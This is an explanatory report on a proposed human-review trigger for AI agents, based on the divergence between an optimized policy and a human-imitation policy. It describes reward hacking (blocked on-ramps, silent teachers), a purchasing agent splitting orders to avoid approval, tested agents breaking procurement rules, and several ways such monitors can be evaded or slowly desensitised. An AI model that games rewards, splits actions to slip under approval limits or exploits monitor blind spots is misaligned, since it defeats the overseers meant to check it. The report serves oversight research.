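# Divergence from Human Imitation as a Trigger for Human Review of AI Agents' Decisions

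## What is compared, and when is a person called in?

Divergence from human imitation is a proposed signal for deciding when an AI agent should stop and wait for a person. An AI agent is software that acts on someone's behalf, for example by placing orders or sending messages, and it may make far more decisions in a day than anyone could check. Under the proposal, a second model predicts what a human would do in the same situation. When the agent picks an action that this model predicts a human would be much less likely to pick, a person reviews the decision before it takes effect, and the agent handles all other decisions alone.

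Related methods were used earlier in driving. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) describe a system that hands over control when a model predicts too large a deviation from a reference driver. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) describe one that alerts the human driver when two steering systems disagree by more than a fixed amount. Both systems compare steering angles, whereas the method in this report compares probabilities. Few researchers have tested this method directly, and most of the evidence comes from systems that share only part of its design.

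### Two policies

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. Zhang and Cho's cars used a simple policy that took in a camera image and output a steering angle and a braking decision. More often, a policy outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent draws its action according to those probabilities.

In imitation learning, an agent acquires a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, the "expert" (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as ordinary supervised learning. Engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, then fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. If the experts are people, the result is an imitation policy, a model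 of what a human would do.

The records contain only what each person did. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads, where the model receives "turn right" rather than "80 percent inclined to turn right". The model therefore has to estimate probabilities from many similar cases. A probability of 0.001 means that people do something about once in a thousand such situations, so a company with a few hundred old orders on file may have no instance of it.

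Another limit of imitation is that the model generally aims to replicate the expert rather than find better strategies, which is a reason to want a second kind of policy. Reinforcement learning produces one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, gives the standard account, in which the agent takes an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and a reward function assigns a number to the action in that situation. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of those numbers. The result is the optimized policy, and the basic objective used to train it does not refer to how people do the job.

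But a good reward function is hard to design. A self-driving car should arrive on time, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law, and a designer has to measure each of these and weigh it against the others. The agent therefore usually trains on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want (the true reward). *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A score is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

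### The procedure

The trigger uses both the optimized policy, π, and the imitation policy, h. In the notation below, s is the situation and a is an action.

1. The agent observes the situation s.
2. Both policies assign a probability to each available action.
3. The agent selects an action a from the optimized policy, without yet carrying it out.
4. The system computes the gap for that action: gap(a) = ln π(a | s) − ln h(a | s).
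5. If the gap is larger than a preset threshold, the system escalates: it holds the decision and passes it to a human reviewer. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The gap is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized policy is to take the action than the imitation policy. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A gap of 0 means the probabilities are equal, 1 nat means a factor of about 2.7, and 3 nats means a factor of about 20. The gap is negative when the imitation policy is more likely to take the action, and a negative gap never triggers a review. The system computes the gap only for actions the agent takes, so an agent that never negotiates where people often do can trigger a review only through what it does instead.

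The hold in step 5 is a design choice. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, studies a clinical-audit agent that finishes its work first. A rule then compares one signal with a threshold and either accepts the result or sends it to human review. Checking the result afterwards is fine for an audit report but suits a purchase less well, since the supplier may already have shipped the goods.

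### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company's supply contract is about to run out and its purchasing agent has four options. The imitation policy, fitted to the choices of the company's human buyers, assigns each option a probability, and the proxy reward assigns each a score, both shown below.

| Action | Imitation probability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: renew with the supplier | 0.60 | 1 |
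| B: negotiate | 0.30 | 2 |
| C: switch supplier | 0.099 | 3 |
| D: split one order into several so that none needs approval | 0.001 | 8 |

The threshold is 3 nats. The numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous agents, describes a procurement agent about to submit a $45,000 order where the workflow limit is $10,000. The system suspends the order and a supply chain manager approves it. Option D is to split such an order into five of $9,000, each under the limit. If the proxy reward counts savings and speed but has no term for a skipped approval, D scores best by a wide margin.

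Human buyers do split orders, so D has a probability above zero. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) looks for order splitting in Colombian public procurement, where purchases bunch just below the value at which a stricter procedure applies. For each small purchase, the study counts other purchases by the same public body in the same product family within 45 days. Purchases just under the cutoff were 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a matching purchase from the same supplier, from a base of 2.0 percent. By this measure, splitting occurs but explains little of the bunching.

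AI agents also break purchasing rules, at least in tests. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) put language models in the role of a company's procurement bot and varied the enforcement details in their instructions. When those details were an unlikely but possible audit and a $2,400 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of following the rules fell from 100 to 34 percent.

### The gap, its ceiling and its average

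Two other quantities are closely related to the gap. The first is surprise, the negative logarithm of the imitation policy's probability for an action, so rare actions have high surprise. In the example, surprise is 0.51 nats for A, 1.20 for B, 2.31 for C and 6.91 for D.

The gap is one surprise minus another. Verdú (2024), in *Relative information spectra with applications to statistical inference*, writes the identity for any two distributions over a countable set of outcomes, and in the present notation it reads:

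gap(a) = [−ln h(a | s)] − [−ln π(a | s)]

The first bracket is the surprise. The second is the same quantity computed from the optimized policy, and it can't be negative because no probability exceeds 1. The gap is therefore never larger than the surprise, and the two are equal only when the optimized policy takes the action with probability 1.

A, B and C all have a surprise below 3 nats, so no optimized policy could set off the trigger by choosing them. With this threshold, any action to which the imitation policy gives a probability above about 5 percent is exempt. Only D can be escalated, and only if the optimized policy gives it a probability above about 2 percent (20 times 0.001). Whether it does depends on how the agent was trained, particularly on whether training kept it close to human behaviour. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would choose D, with a gap of 6.91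 nats.

Surprise alone, without the subtraction, is hard to use as a trigger for language-model agents. Their actions are text, and a command or message can take so many forms that any exact wording is improbable. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured the surprise of actions under a base model, the language model before reinforcement learning. The trained agent's actions averaged 12.20 and the base model's own actions averaged 10.25, so a limit of 3 on surprise would have stopped even the base model's average action. Subtracting the second bracket removes the improbability that both policies share.

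Zhu and colleagues also added up log-ratios of the same form as the gap over whole runs, counting the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. For the trained agent's successful runs the total climbed to about 228. Modest differences can pile up over a long task, then, and a trigger that looks at one decision at a time is a different rule from one that keeps a running total. The proposal concerns single decisions. (The base model in this study is not a model of human actions, and nobody escalated anything, so the figures describe a close relative of the gap.)

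The second neighbouring quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average gap in a given situation, with each action weighted by how often the optimized policy would take it. This average is never negative, even though single gaps can be, and it is zero only when the two policies agree exactly.

The trigger uses the gap for the action at hand because the average over all actions can be small even when the gap for one of them is large. For example, a policy might match the human buyers except that it splits orders 3 percent of the time, with the other three options scaled down to make room. Its KL divergence would be only about 0.07 nats, but each time it split an order, the gap for that decision would be 3.4 nats, and the case would go to a reviewer.

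Both numbers can be read as evidence about which of two policies is acting. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the KL divergence as the evidence one would expect to get if the optimized policy were acting. The gap is the evidence from a single action. Someone who began with even odds and then saw an action with a gap of 3 nats should put the odds at about 20 to 1 that the optimized policy chose it. The formula includes neither harm nor reward, so using the gap as an alarm assumes that the actions worth reviewing are those typical of the optimizer and untypical of people.

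### Why the bet appeals

Part of the appeal is familiarity. A company knows from long experience what its buyers do, including their mistakes, and has developed its checks from that experience. Cohen and colleagues call keeping an agent near a more familiar base policy an appealing and popular proposal, though they go on to find serious problems with it. If some very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy, a tight limit on the KL divergence keeps it unlikely. They assume only that the humans behind the base policy would avoid the particular outcomes one is worried about. They discuss a constraint during training, while the trigger makes the same kind of comparison later, when the agent is about to act.

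The other part concerns where reward functions go wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a road on which a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy reward. Under typical human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when optimized for average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them stood still. Measured by total commute time, this was about 25 times worse than the base policy. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a model of human driving would have assigned a very low probability to the action that exploited the faulty reward. In the other four test environments, which included insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions, the proxy also tracked the true reward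 under the base policy but stopped tracking it under optimization.

Designers choose a score with ordinary behaviour in mind, and they notice its errors there. An error in how it scores behaviour that nobody tries can survive, and a strong optimizer is rewarded for finding it. Quantilizers, agents that sample from the best-scoring fraction of what a human might do, are based on a similar idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), a notice about Jessica Taylor's quantilizer proposal, gives the example of a system built to cure cancer that could lower cancer rates by making some other terminal illness more common. If that plan is very unlikely under the human-based distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt it, even where a badly specified goal scores it highly.

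The trigger also doesn't need a list of forbidden actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a more common rule, which is to escalate when the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. Option D splits the order to stay under that limit. Treating every purchase as irreversible would catch it, but would also stop every other order. The gap could single out Option D even if nobody had thought of order splitting beforehand.

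### Two ways to fail

A false alarm is an escalated decision that was acceptable. For example, the agent may have split the order because the goods were going to four sites, each with its own budget, and any manager would have agreed. If neither policy's input records that reason, the gap is the same as for an improper split. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a study of monitors that watch a robot while it works, uses a closely related measure, the false positive rate, which is the probability that the monitor fires during a run that ends in success.

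A trigger can also produce a miss, which is a harmful decision that goes ahead without escalation. Suppose the current supplier has been overcharging for years and the agent renews the contract. Most human buyers would have renewed as well, so the gap for A can't exceed 0.51 nats, and no one is called in to review the decision.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of failure but increases the other. At 2 nats, a factor of about 7.4, switching supplier triggers review if the optimized policy chooses it more than 73 percent of the time. At 4 nats, a factor of about 55, even order splitting escapes review unless the optimized policy chooses it more than about 5.5 percent of the time. To catch the bad renewal, the threshold would have to drop below 0.51 nats, and the reviewer could then also see a large share of the agent's ordinary negotiations and changes of supplier.

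## What does the gap measure in an agent trained to stay close to human behaviour?

How often the purchasing agent splits orders depends on its training. A short formula gives the frequency for one common method, KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to maximize its proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from a reference policy, here the imitation policy. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as products of this method, with a purely predictive model as the reference. In an agent trained to the optimum of this objective, the gap measures proxy reward.

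### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single decision, and let Q(a) be the proxy reward the agent expects from action a. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = Σ π(a) [Q(a) − β ln(π(a) / h(a))]

This is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, so β is the price of one nat. To find the maximum, define a number Z and a candidate policy π*:

Z = Σ h(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

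π*(a) = h(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms of the second line gives Q(a) = β ln Z + β ln(π*(a) / h(a)). Putting that into the objective, the h terms cancel and leave

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Its probabilities are the human probabilities, each multiplied by exp(Q/β) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

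The best achievable value, β ln Z, is the soft value, V. It lies between the average score of the imitation policy's actions and the highest score on offer. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the gap:

gap(a) = ln π*(a) − ln h(a) = (Q(a) − V) / β

Q(a) − V is the action's advantage, the amount by which its expected proxy reward exceeds the soft value. A trigger set at τ nats therefore escalates an action when Q(a) exceeds V + βτ. In this agent, a trigger meant to catch behaviour unlike a human's limits how high an action can score on the agent's own proxy before it is escalated.

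It also follows that, within one situation, two actions with the same score have the same gap, even if people take one of them ten times as often as the other. An action's rarity among humans determines its surprise, which is the ceiling on its gap. At the optimum, rarity affects the gap itself only through V, which all the actions share.

In a task with several steps, Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next situation, and the formula for the gap stays the same. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so the gap matches the advantage only approximately. This match does not hold for an agent trained without the penalty.

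### The purchasing agent again

With β = 1, the four options from the earlier example come out as follows.

| Action | Imitation probability | Proxy reward | Optimized probability | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: renew | 0.60 | 1 | 0.185 | −1.18 |
| B: negotiate | 0.30 | 2 | 0.251 | −0.18 |
| C: switch supplier | 0.099 | 3 | 0.226 | 0.82 |
| D: split the order | 0.001 | 8 | 0.338 | 5.82 |

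Z is 8.82, so the soft value is 2.18, and each option's gap is its proxy reward minus 2.18. The KL divergence is 1.89 nats. At a threshold of 3 nats, only D goes to a reviewer, but the agent now chooses D about a third of the time.

Now suppose that D were something harmless, such as claiming a volume rebate that one buyer in a thousand knows about, and that the rebate really was worth 8. Every number in the table would stay the same, because the formula uses the imitation policy and the proxy reward but not the true reward. We therefore can't tell from an advantage of 5.82 alone whether it reflects a real improvement, an error in the proxy reward, or some of each. If humans rarely take an action, that is some reason to suspect an error, as with the blocked on-ramps, but an improvement that people have missed would also be rare.

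Changing β moves all the gaps.

| β | Gap for A | Gap for B | Gap for C | Gap for D | Probability of D | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.10 | −5.10 | −3.10 | 6.90 | 0.993 | 6.83 |
| 1 | −1.18 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 5.82 | 0.338 | 1.89 |
| 2 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3.17 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 2.13 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

A stronger penalty (a higher β) makes the bad action rarer but can also hide the remaining cases from the reviewer. At β = 0.5 the agent splits nearly every order, and the gap for D is close to its ceiling of 6.91. At β = 2 it would split about 24 orders in a thousand, all of which the reviewer would see. At β = 3 it would split about 8 in a thousand, still eight times the human rate, and the reviewer would see none of them.

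This happens because a threshold fixed in nats corresponds to a different reward threshold at each value of β. An action has to score above 5.18 to trigger review at β = 1, above 7.67 at β = 2 and above 10.60 at β = 3. Anyone who retrains the agent with a different β therefore has to reset the threshold. Rescaling the reward also requires a reset, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

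### Adding up over a task

Most tasks take many decisions. The probability of a whole run is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the run. The logarithm of that ratio is the sum of the gaps. Averaging over the optimized policy's runs gives the chain rule: the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole runs is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step.

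Cohen and colleagues use a lifetime limit of this kind and make it stricter by taking the worst case over everything the agent might observe. A lifetime limit and a per-decision trigger can give very different results. At β = 3, the purchasing agent's KL divergence is only 0.039 nats per decision, and none of its four options can trigger a review. But after about 77 such contracts, the expected total reaches 3 nats, which is the threshold for a single decision.

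KL divergence also depends on which policy comes first. KL(π‖h) averages over what the agent does, and KL(h‖π) averages over what the imitation policy would do. At β = 1, KL(π‖h) is 1.89 nats and KL(h‖π) is 0.67 nats. The training objective uses KL(π‖h), which is infinite if the agent ever does something to which the imitation policy gives probability zero. It penalises the agent much less for dropping a human habit. If an agent never renewed a contract but kept the other options in their human proportions, KL(π‖h) would be 0.92 nats, whereas KL(h‖π) would be infinite.

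Training the imitation policy h controls KL(humans‖h), the divergence from the humans to the policy. This divergence heavily penalises a model for ruling out something people do, but hardly penalises it for giving a little probability to something they never do. Suppose this company's buyers never split orders. A model that gives splitting a probability of 0.001 is then only 0.001 nats away from them in this direction. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence from the agent to the humans can be infinite even when the divergences from the agent to the imitation policy and from the humans to the imitation policy are both arbitrarily small. At β = 1 the gap for D would be 5.82 nats, when the same gap measured against the real buyers should be infinite. At β = 3 it would be 2.13 nats, and the split order would go through.

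### Similar actions, different situations

All of these quantities compare actions in a given situation. They don't account for how the agent got there, and small differences in action can add up to large differences in the situations it reaches.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward prioritised the cost of insulin, and one trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. The two policies' individual decisions looked alike, yet the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A trigger that checked each decision separately would have had little divergence to detect.

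They also prove a general version, using a small artificial environment. In one part of it, the agent nearly always starts in a good state and can move to a bad state from which it cannot return. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 percent per step and a second policy with probability 2 percent. The gap for leaving is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the KL divergence in the good state is about 0.004 nats. But the share of discounted time spent in the bad state, within this part of the environment, rises from a half under the base policy to two thirds under the second. As the discount factor approaches 1, the construction makes both leaving probabilities smaller, so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero while the shift in where the agent spends its time stays about the same.

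The proxy reward in this construction scores the bad state as good, so the second policy gains proxy reward and loses true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that such an environment exists for a very broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including the KL penalty at any strength. They choose the environment after the penalty is fixed, so the proof only rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, and a given penalty may still work well in a particular job.

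A cap on the running total would limit drift in principle, because two policies can't differ more in the situations they reach than in the histories that lead there. But long tasks accumulate large totals even when they go well (228 nats in Zhu and colleagues' successful runs), and a cap high enough to allow such totals would permit almost any drift.

The alternative is to compare situations directly. A policy's occupancy measure, μ, is the discounted share of time it spends in situation s taking action a:

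μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over t of γ^t × [1 if s_t = s and a_t = a, otherwise 0]

Here γ is the discount factor. A policy's average reward is simply the reward averaged over this distribution, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same reward, whatever the reward function is. Dividing one policy's occupancy by the other's and taking logarithms gives

ln [μ_π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a)] = ln [μ_π(s) / μ_h(s)] + gap(a)

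The first term on the right is how much more time the agent spends in this situation than the imitation policy would. The trigger uses only the second term.

The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that writes a single reply, because the prompts come from the same source under both policies. The KL versions also agree for text written one token at a time, where the situation is all the text so far and only one sequence of choices leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ once language models act over many turns or use tools.

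### Penalizing occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee based on occupancy measures that uses the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so very large ratios count for far more. The purchasing example is a one-step task, so its action distribution and occupancy measure are the same. At β = 1, its KL is 1.89 and its chi-squared is about 114, nearly all of it from D.

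Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent gains one standard deviation of proxy reward. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, and reward hacking is possible. The bound only applies if the agent never goes anywhere the base policy never goes.

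To test the idea, they trained agents with each kind of penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Best action-based penalty | Best occupancy-based penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
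| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as action-based |

The most telling result is from insulin dosing, where the best action-based penalty left patients about as well off as the base policy did, while the occupancy-based penalty scored close to the −43.4 of an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic, the two penalties did about equally well, which fits the hack there, because the action itself was the unusual part.

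These results come from a related method, which penalised divergence during training and didn't send decisions to humans for review. The base policies were also only partly based on human behaviour. The insulin policy imitated a standard control algorithm, and the traffic policy imitated a mathematical model of drivers. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a designer in the field couldn't do.

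That last objection comes from Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a follow-up that trains the agent against the worst true reward consistent with a given r. With rewards in standard deviations as before, the worst case has an exact formula:

worst-case true gain = r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the example above, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.50 at a χ² of 1.25, and from −0.25 to −0.24 at a χ² of 4. There is no bound where the base policy never goes, because the correlation carries no information there and the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

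Agents trained this way did far better in the worst case. In traffic, the worst-case reward was −268 standard deviations, compared with about −19,600 for the original occupancy method. This improvement is expected, since Liu and colleagues trained their agents on worst-case reward. On the environments' true rewards, their main method beat the original in pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing but lost to it in traffic, tomato watering and the chatbot task.

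Liu and colleagues also found a measurement problem, which matters more for a trigger. The original method estimates the occupancy ratio with a discriminator, a network trained to identify which of two policies produced a given situation and action. When Liu and colleagues reran the original code on traffic, the discriminator's error stayed at about 1.4, the error expected from random guessing. With much more training, it fell below 0.2. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator in the insulin environment and found it accurate, so the fault may not extend to every environment. The original traffic result is still hard to interpret, because the agent improved under a penalty that was apparently close to noise.

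### What an occupancy-based trigger would need

A live version could simply compare the discriminator's output for each proposed action with a threshold, instead of using the gap, because a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. But it would be hard to get a discriminator good enough to rely on.

The discriminator needs samples of both human and agent behaviour. Human records could supply the first, provided they show the situations people were in as well as what they did. To supply the second, the agent must already have been running, either in a simulator or with somebody checking all of its work. Liu and colleagues used batches of 40,000 samples in traffic and 100,000 in insulin dosing, and refitted the discriminator at every round of training. A company would have to refit it whenever the agent changed, and probably whenever the company's market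 changed.

Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The bound is also an average over the situations that the base policy visits, so it gives little weight to rare situations, which matter most for an alarm. In the pandemic and insulin environments, the discriminator detected no situations outside the base policy's range, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

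Laidlaw and colleagues capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward because it sometimes became extremely large, and they discarded the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when estimating the chi-squared divergence. Both steps help keep training stable, but they would make a review trigger less effective because those extreme values are the cases it is meant to catch.

The reviewer's job would change as well. Suppose the insulin agent has let a patient's glucose drift out of range and now proposes a sensible dose. The gap is near zero but the situation term is large, so the system escalates a sound decision. Approving or rejecting that dose would not deal with the drift. The reviewer would need to see the decisions that led up to this one and have the power to take over the case.

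A trigger could run without a known r, but r is needed to turn its readings into a guarantee about true reward. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the best-performing setting of r ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in insulin dosing. They suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's situations and actions. Reviewers' verdicts on escalated cases can't replace that sample because the base policy hardly ever produces such cases, so the company would also have to pay people to judge a sample of ordinary human decisions.

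## Does a small gap mean that a decision is safe?

Whether a small gap is reassuring depends on the imitation policy. As the order-splitting example showed, an agent can do something no person would do and stay under the threshold if the imitation policy gives that action some probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that even careful imitation policies give some probability to such actions, and that this flaw is worst in situations nobody has met before. Their results concern a KL limit during training, but the flaw is in the imitation policy, which the trigger also uses.

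### What an imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues use two coins to prove that an agent can be close to the imitation policy and infinitely far from the human. The human's coin never lands heads. The imitation policy's coin lands heads, say, once in 200 tosses, so the human is only 0.005 nats away from it. An agent that copies the imitation policy's coin exactly has a gap of zero, but it sometimes does what the human never does.

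More data would make the stray heads rarer, but only in situations that the data cover. Cohen and colleagues use a Bayesian imitator to study the other situations. The imitator starts with many candidate models of the human, gives each a weight, and predicts with their weighted average. Each time the human acts, models that gave the action a high probability gain weight and the rest lose it.

Suppose two candidate models remain for the purchasing example. In the first, buyers never split orders. In the second, they never split orders until the company installs new ordering software, and always split them afterwards. The second model seems implausible and has a weight of only 0.001. But all the records predate the software, and both models predict them equally well, so adding more old records would not change the weights. The imitation policy therefore gives splitting a probability of 0.001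 on the first order after the software is installed.

Some silly models keep more weight than others. In Cohen and colleagues' version, each candidate is a computer program whose starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, which is a way of formalising Occam's razor. Behaviour with a short description, such as maximising a reward, therefore keeps a relatively high probability in a new situation, whether or not any human would behave that way.

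### The theorem

Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises x. Let ξ be the Bayesian imitator, U the score the agent maximizes, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Pick any target v below the best achievable expected score. Then there is a policy π that scores above v and satisfies

KL(π‖ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) bits

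The KL divergence here covers the rest of the agent's run, ξ(history) is the probability the imitator gave to everything so far, d is a small constant, and a bit is about 0.69 nats. The last term is the hardest to interpret, but we can often choose v to make the product a simple number. Roughly, once something new and simple has happened, the agent can pursue the proxy almost perfectly with only as much divergence as the number of bits needed to describe the proxy, the event and the target.

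The proof takes any candidate program for the human and adds an instruction to stop imitating once E has happened and search for a policy that scores above v. The instruction adds Δ bits, where Δ is the right-hand side of the bound, so the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. Across all candidates, the altered programs therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight when E happens, and they predict that the human will now behave exactly like π.

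The bound contains neither the amount of human data nor the length of the run. More data can include more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this helps very little, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. New calendar dates alone are a continuing source of new events. The event can also come late, since an agent can imitate people until then and keep its whole KL allowance for afterwards.

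The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every computable model, which no real system can do. It also shows only that such a policy exists, and training might never find it. The result is worrying only where a near-maximal proxy reward means a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues assume.

### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, played by the open-weight language model Mixtral. The agent's reward was the score, from 0 to 1, that a sentiment classifier gave each student reply. The base version of Mixtral also served as the imitation policy, although it predicts text in general rather than what a teacher would write. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens (word fragments), and each agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the conversation.

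The teacher agents earned points for their students' good mood, but they learned to say nothing instead of praising them. An empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and because empty lines are short, many of them fit into one conversation. The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more. The agents allowed 10 nats couldn't guarantee silence within that limit, but they used nearly all of it trying and partly succeeded.

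Cohen and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. The researchers also did few runs (three with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which they discarded because it had learned to earn much less reward).

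An agent allowed 10 nats of divergence from its base model can make a kind of conversation about 22,000 times more likely than it was under that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged further from real people than from the base model that imitates them. Nobody counted such conversations, so this is a judgement.

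### Would a trigger have caught it?

The agents used most of their budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained some blank lines, the base model itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation but kept the budget the same, agents with a 10-nat budget were silent about as often as before, and agents with a 20-nat budget were silent more often.

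Nobody attached a trigger to these agents, so we can only infer what one would have done. Averaged over 256 tokens, a divergence of 20 nats is 0.08 nats per token, far below any sensible threshold. But because the divergence came early, a 3-nat trigger would probably have fired at the switch to silence and not again. It might also have missed the switch if the divergence was spread over a dozen tokens. At best, the reviewer would have seen one blank reply, which looks like a harmless slip. If the reviewer approved it, the blank reply would have become part of the transcript, and further silence would then have had a small gap.

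In the example with two models of the company's buyers, suppose the agent always splits orders once the new software is in. Its first split has a gap of 6.91 nats and goes to a reviewer. If the reviewer lets it through, the split joins the history. The first model is then ruled out because it gave the split a probability of zero. The second model gets all the weight, and the gap for the next split is zero. This result depends on the imitation policy treating the agent's past actions as a person's, as Mixtral did with the transcript.

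The theorem's proof also implies a limit on the number of alarms, although Cohen and colleagues don't discuss triggers. The proof bounds the sum of the gaps along every possible course of action, as well as on average. A deterministic policy has no negative gaps, so if the bound were 40 bits (28 nats), at most nine decisions in the rest of the agent's run could have a gap above 3 nats.

Even the first split may not trigger an alarm. At β = 3, the purchasing agent's occasional splits already stay under the threshold. If one split in the history is enough to raise the probability that the imitation policy assigns to further splits, this agent's first split will raise it without any review.

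### Rare actions with huge scores

The silent teacher diverged sharply once and then stayed where it was. An agent could also do something extreme very rarely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error and examine what happens when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a huge value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

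They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the true utility is light-tailed, such a policy may have no more true utility than the base policy. To construct one, they pick a cut-off t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. As an invented example, let c be 10 and suppose the base policy is an imitation policy that scores above t with probability 1/t³. The average proxy reward then rises by about 15 in both rows below.

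| Cut-off t | Imitation probability of scoring above t | Agent's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Gap for those actions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 16.1 |
| 100,000 | 10^−15 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 25.3 |

As the extreme actions get rarer, the KL divergence shrinks, but the gap for those actions grows for every distribution with a finite mean, because the imitation probability then falls faster than 1/t. So a KL penalty fails to prevent a policy of this kind, but the trigger would fire each time the policy took one of the extreme actions. This advantage is again an inference, and it holds only if the system computes the gap for the whole action, because 16 nats spread evenly over a message of 1,000 tokens is only 0.016 nats per token.

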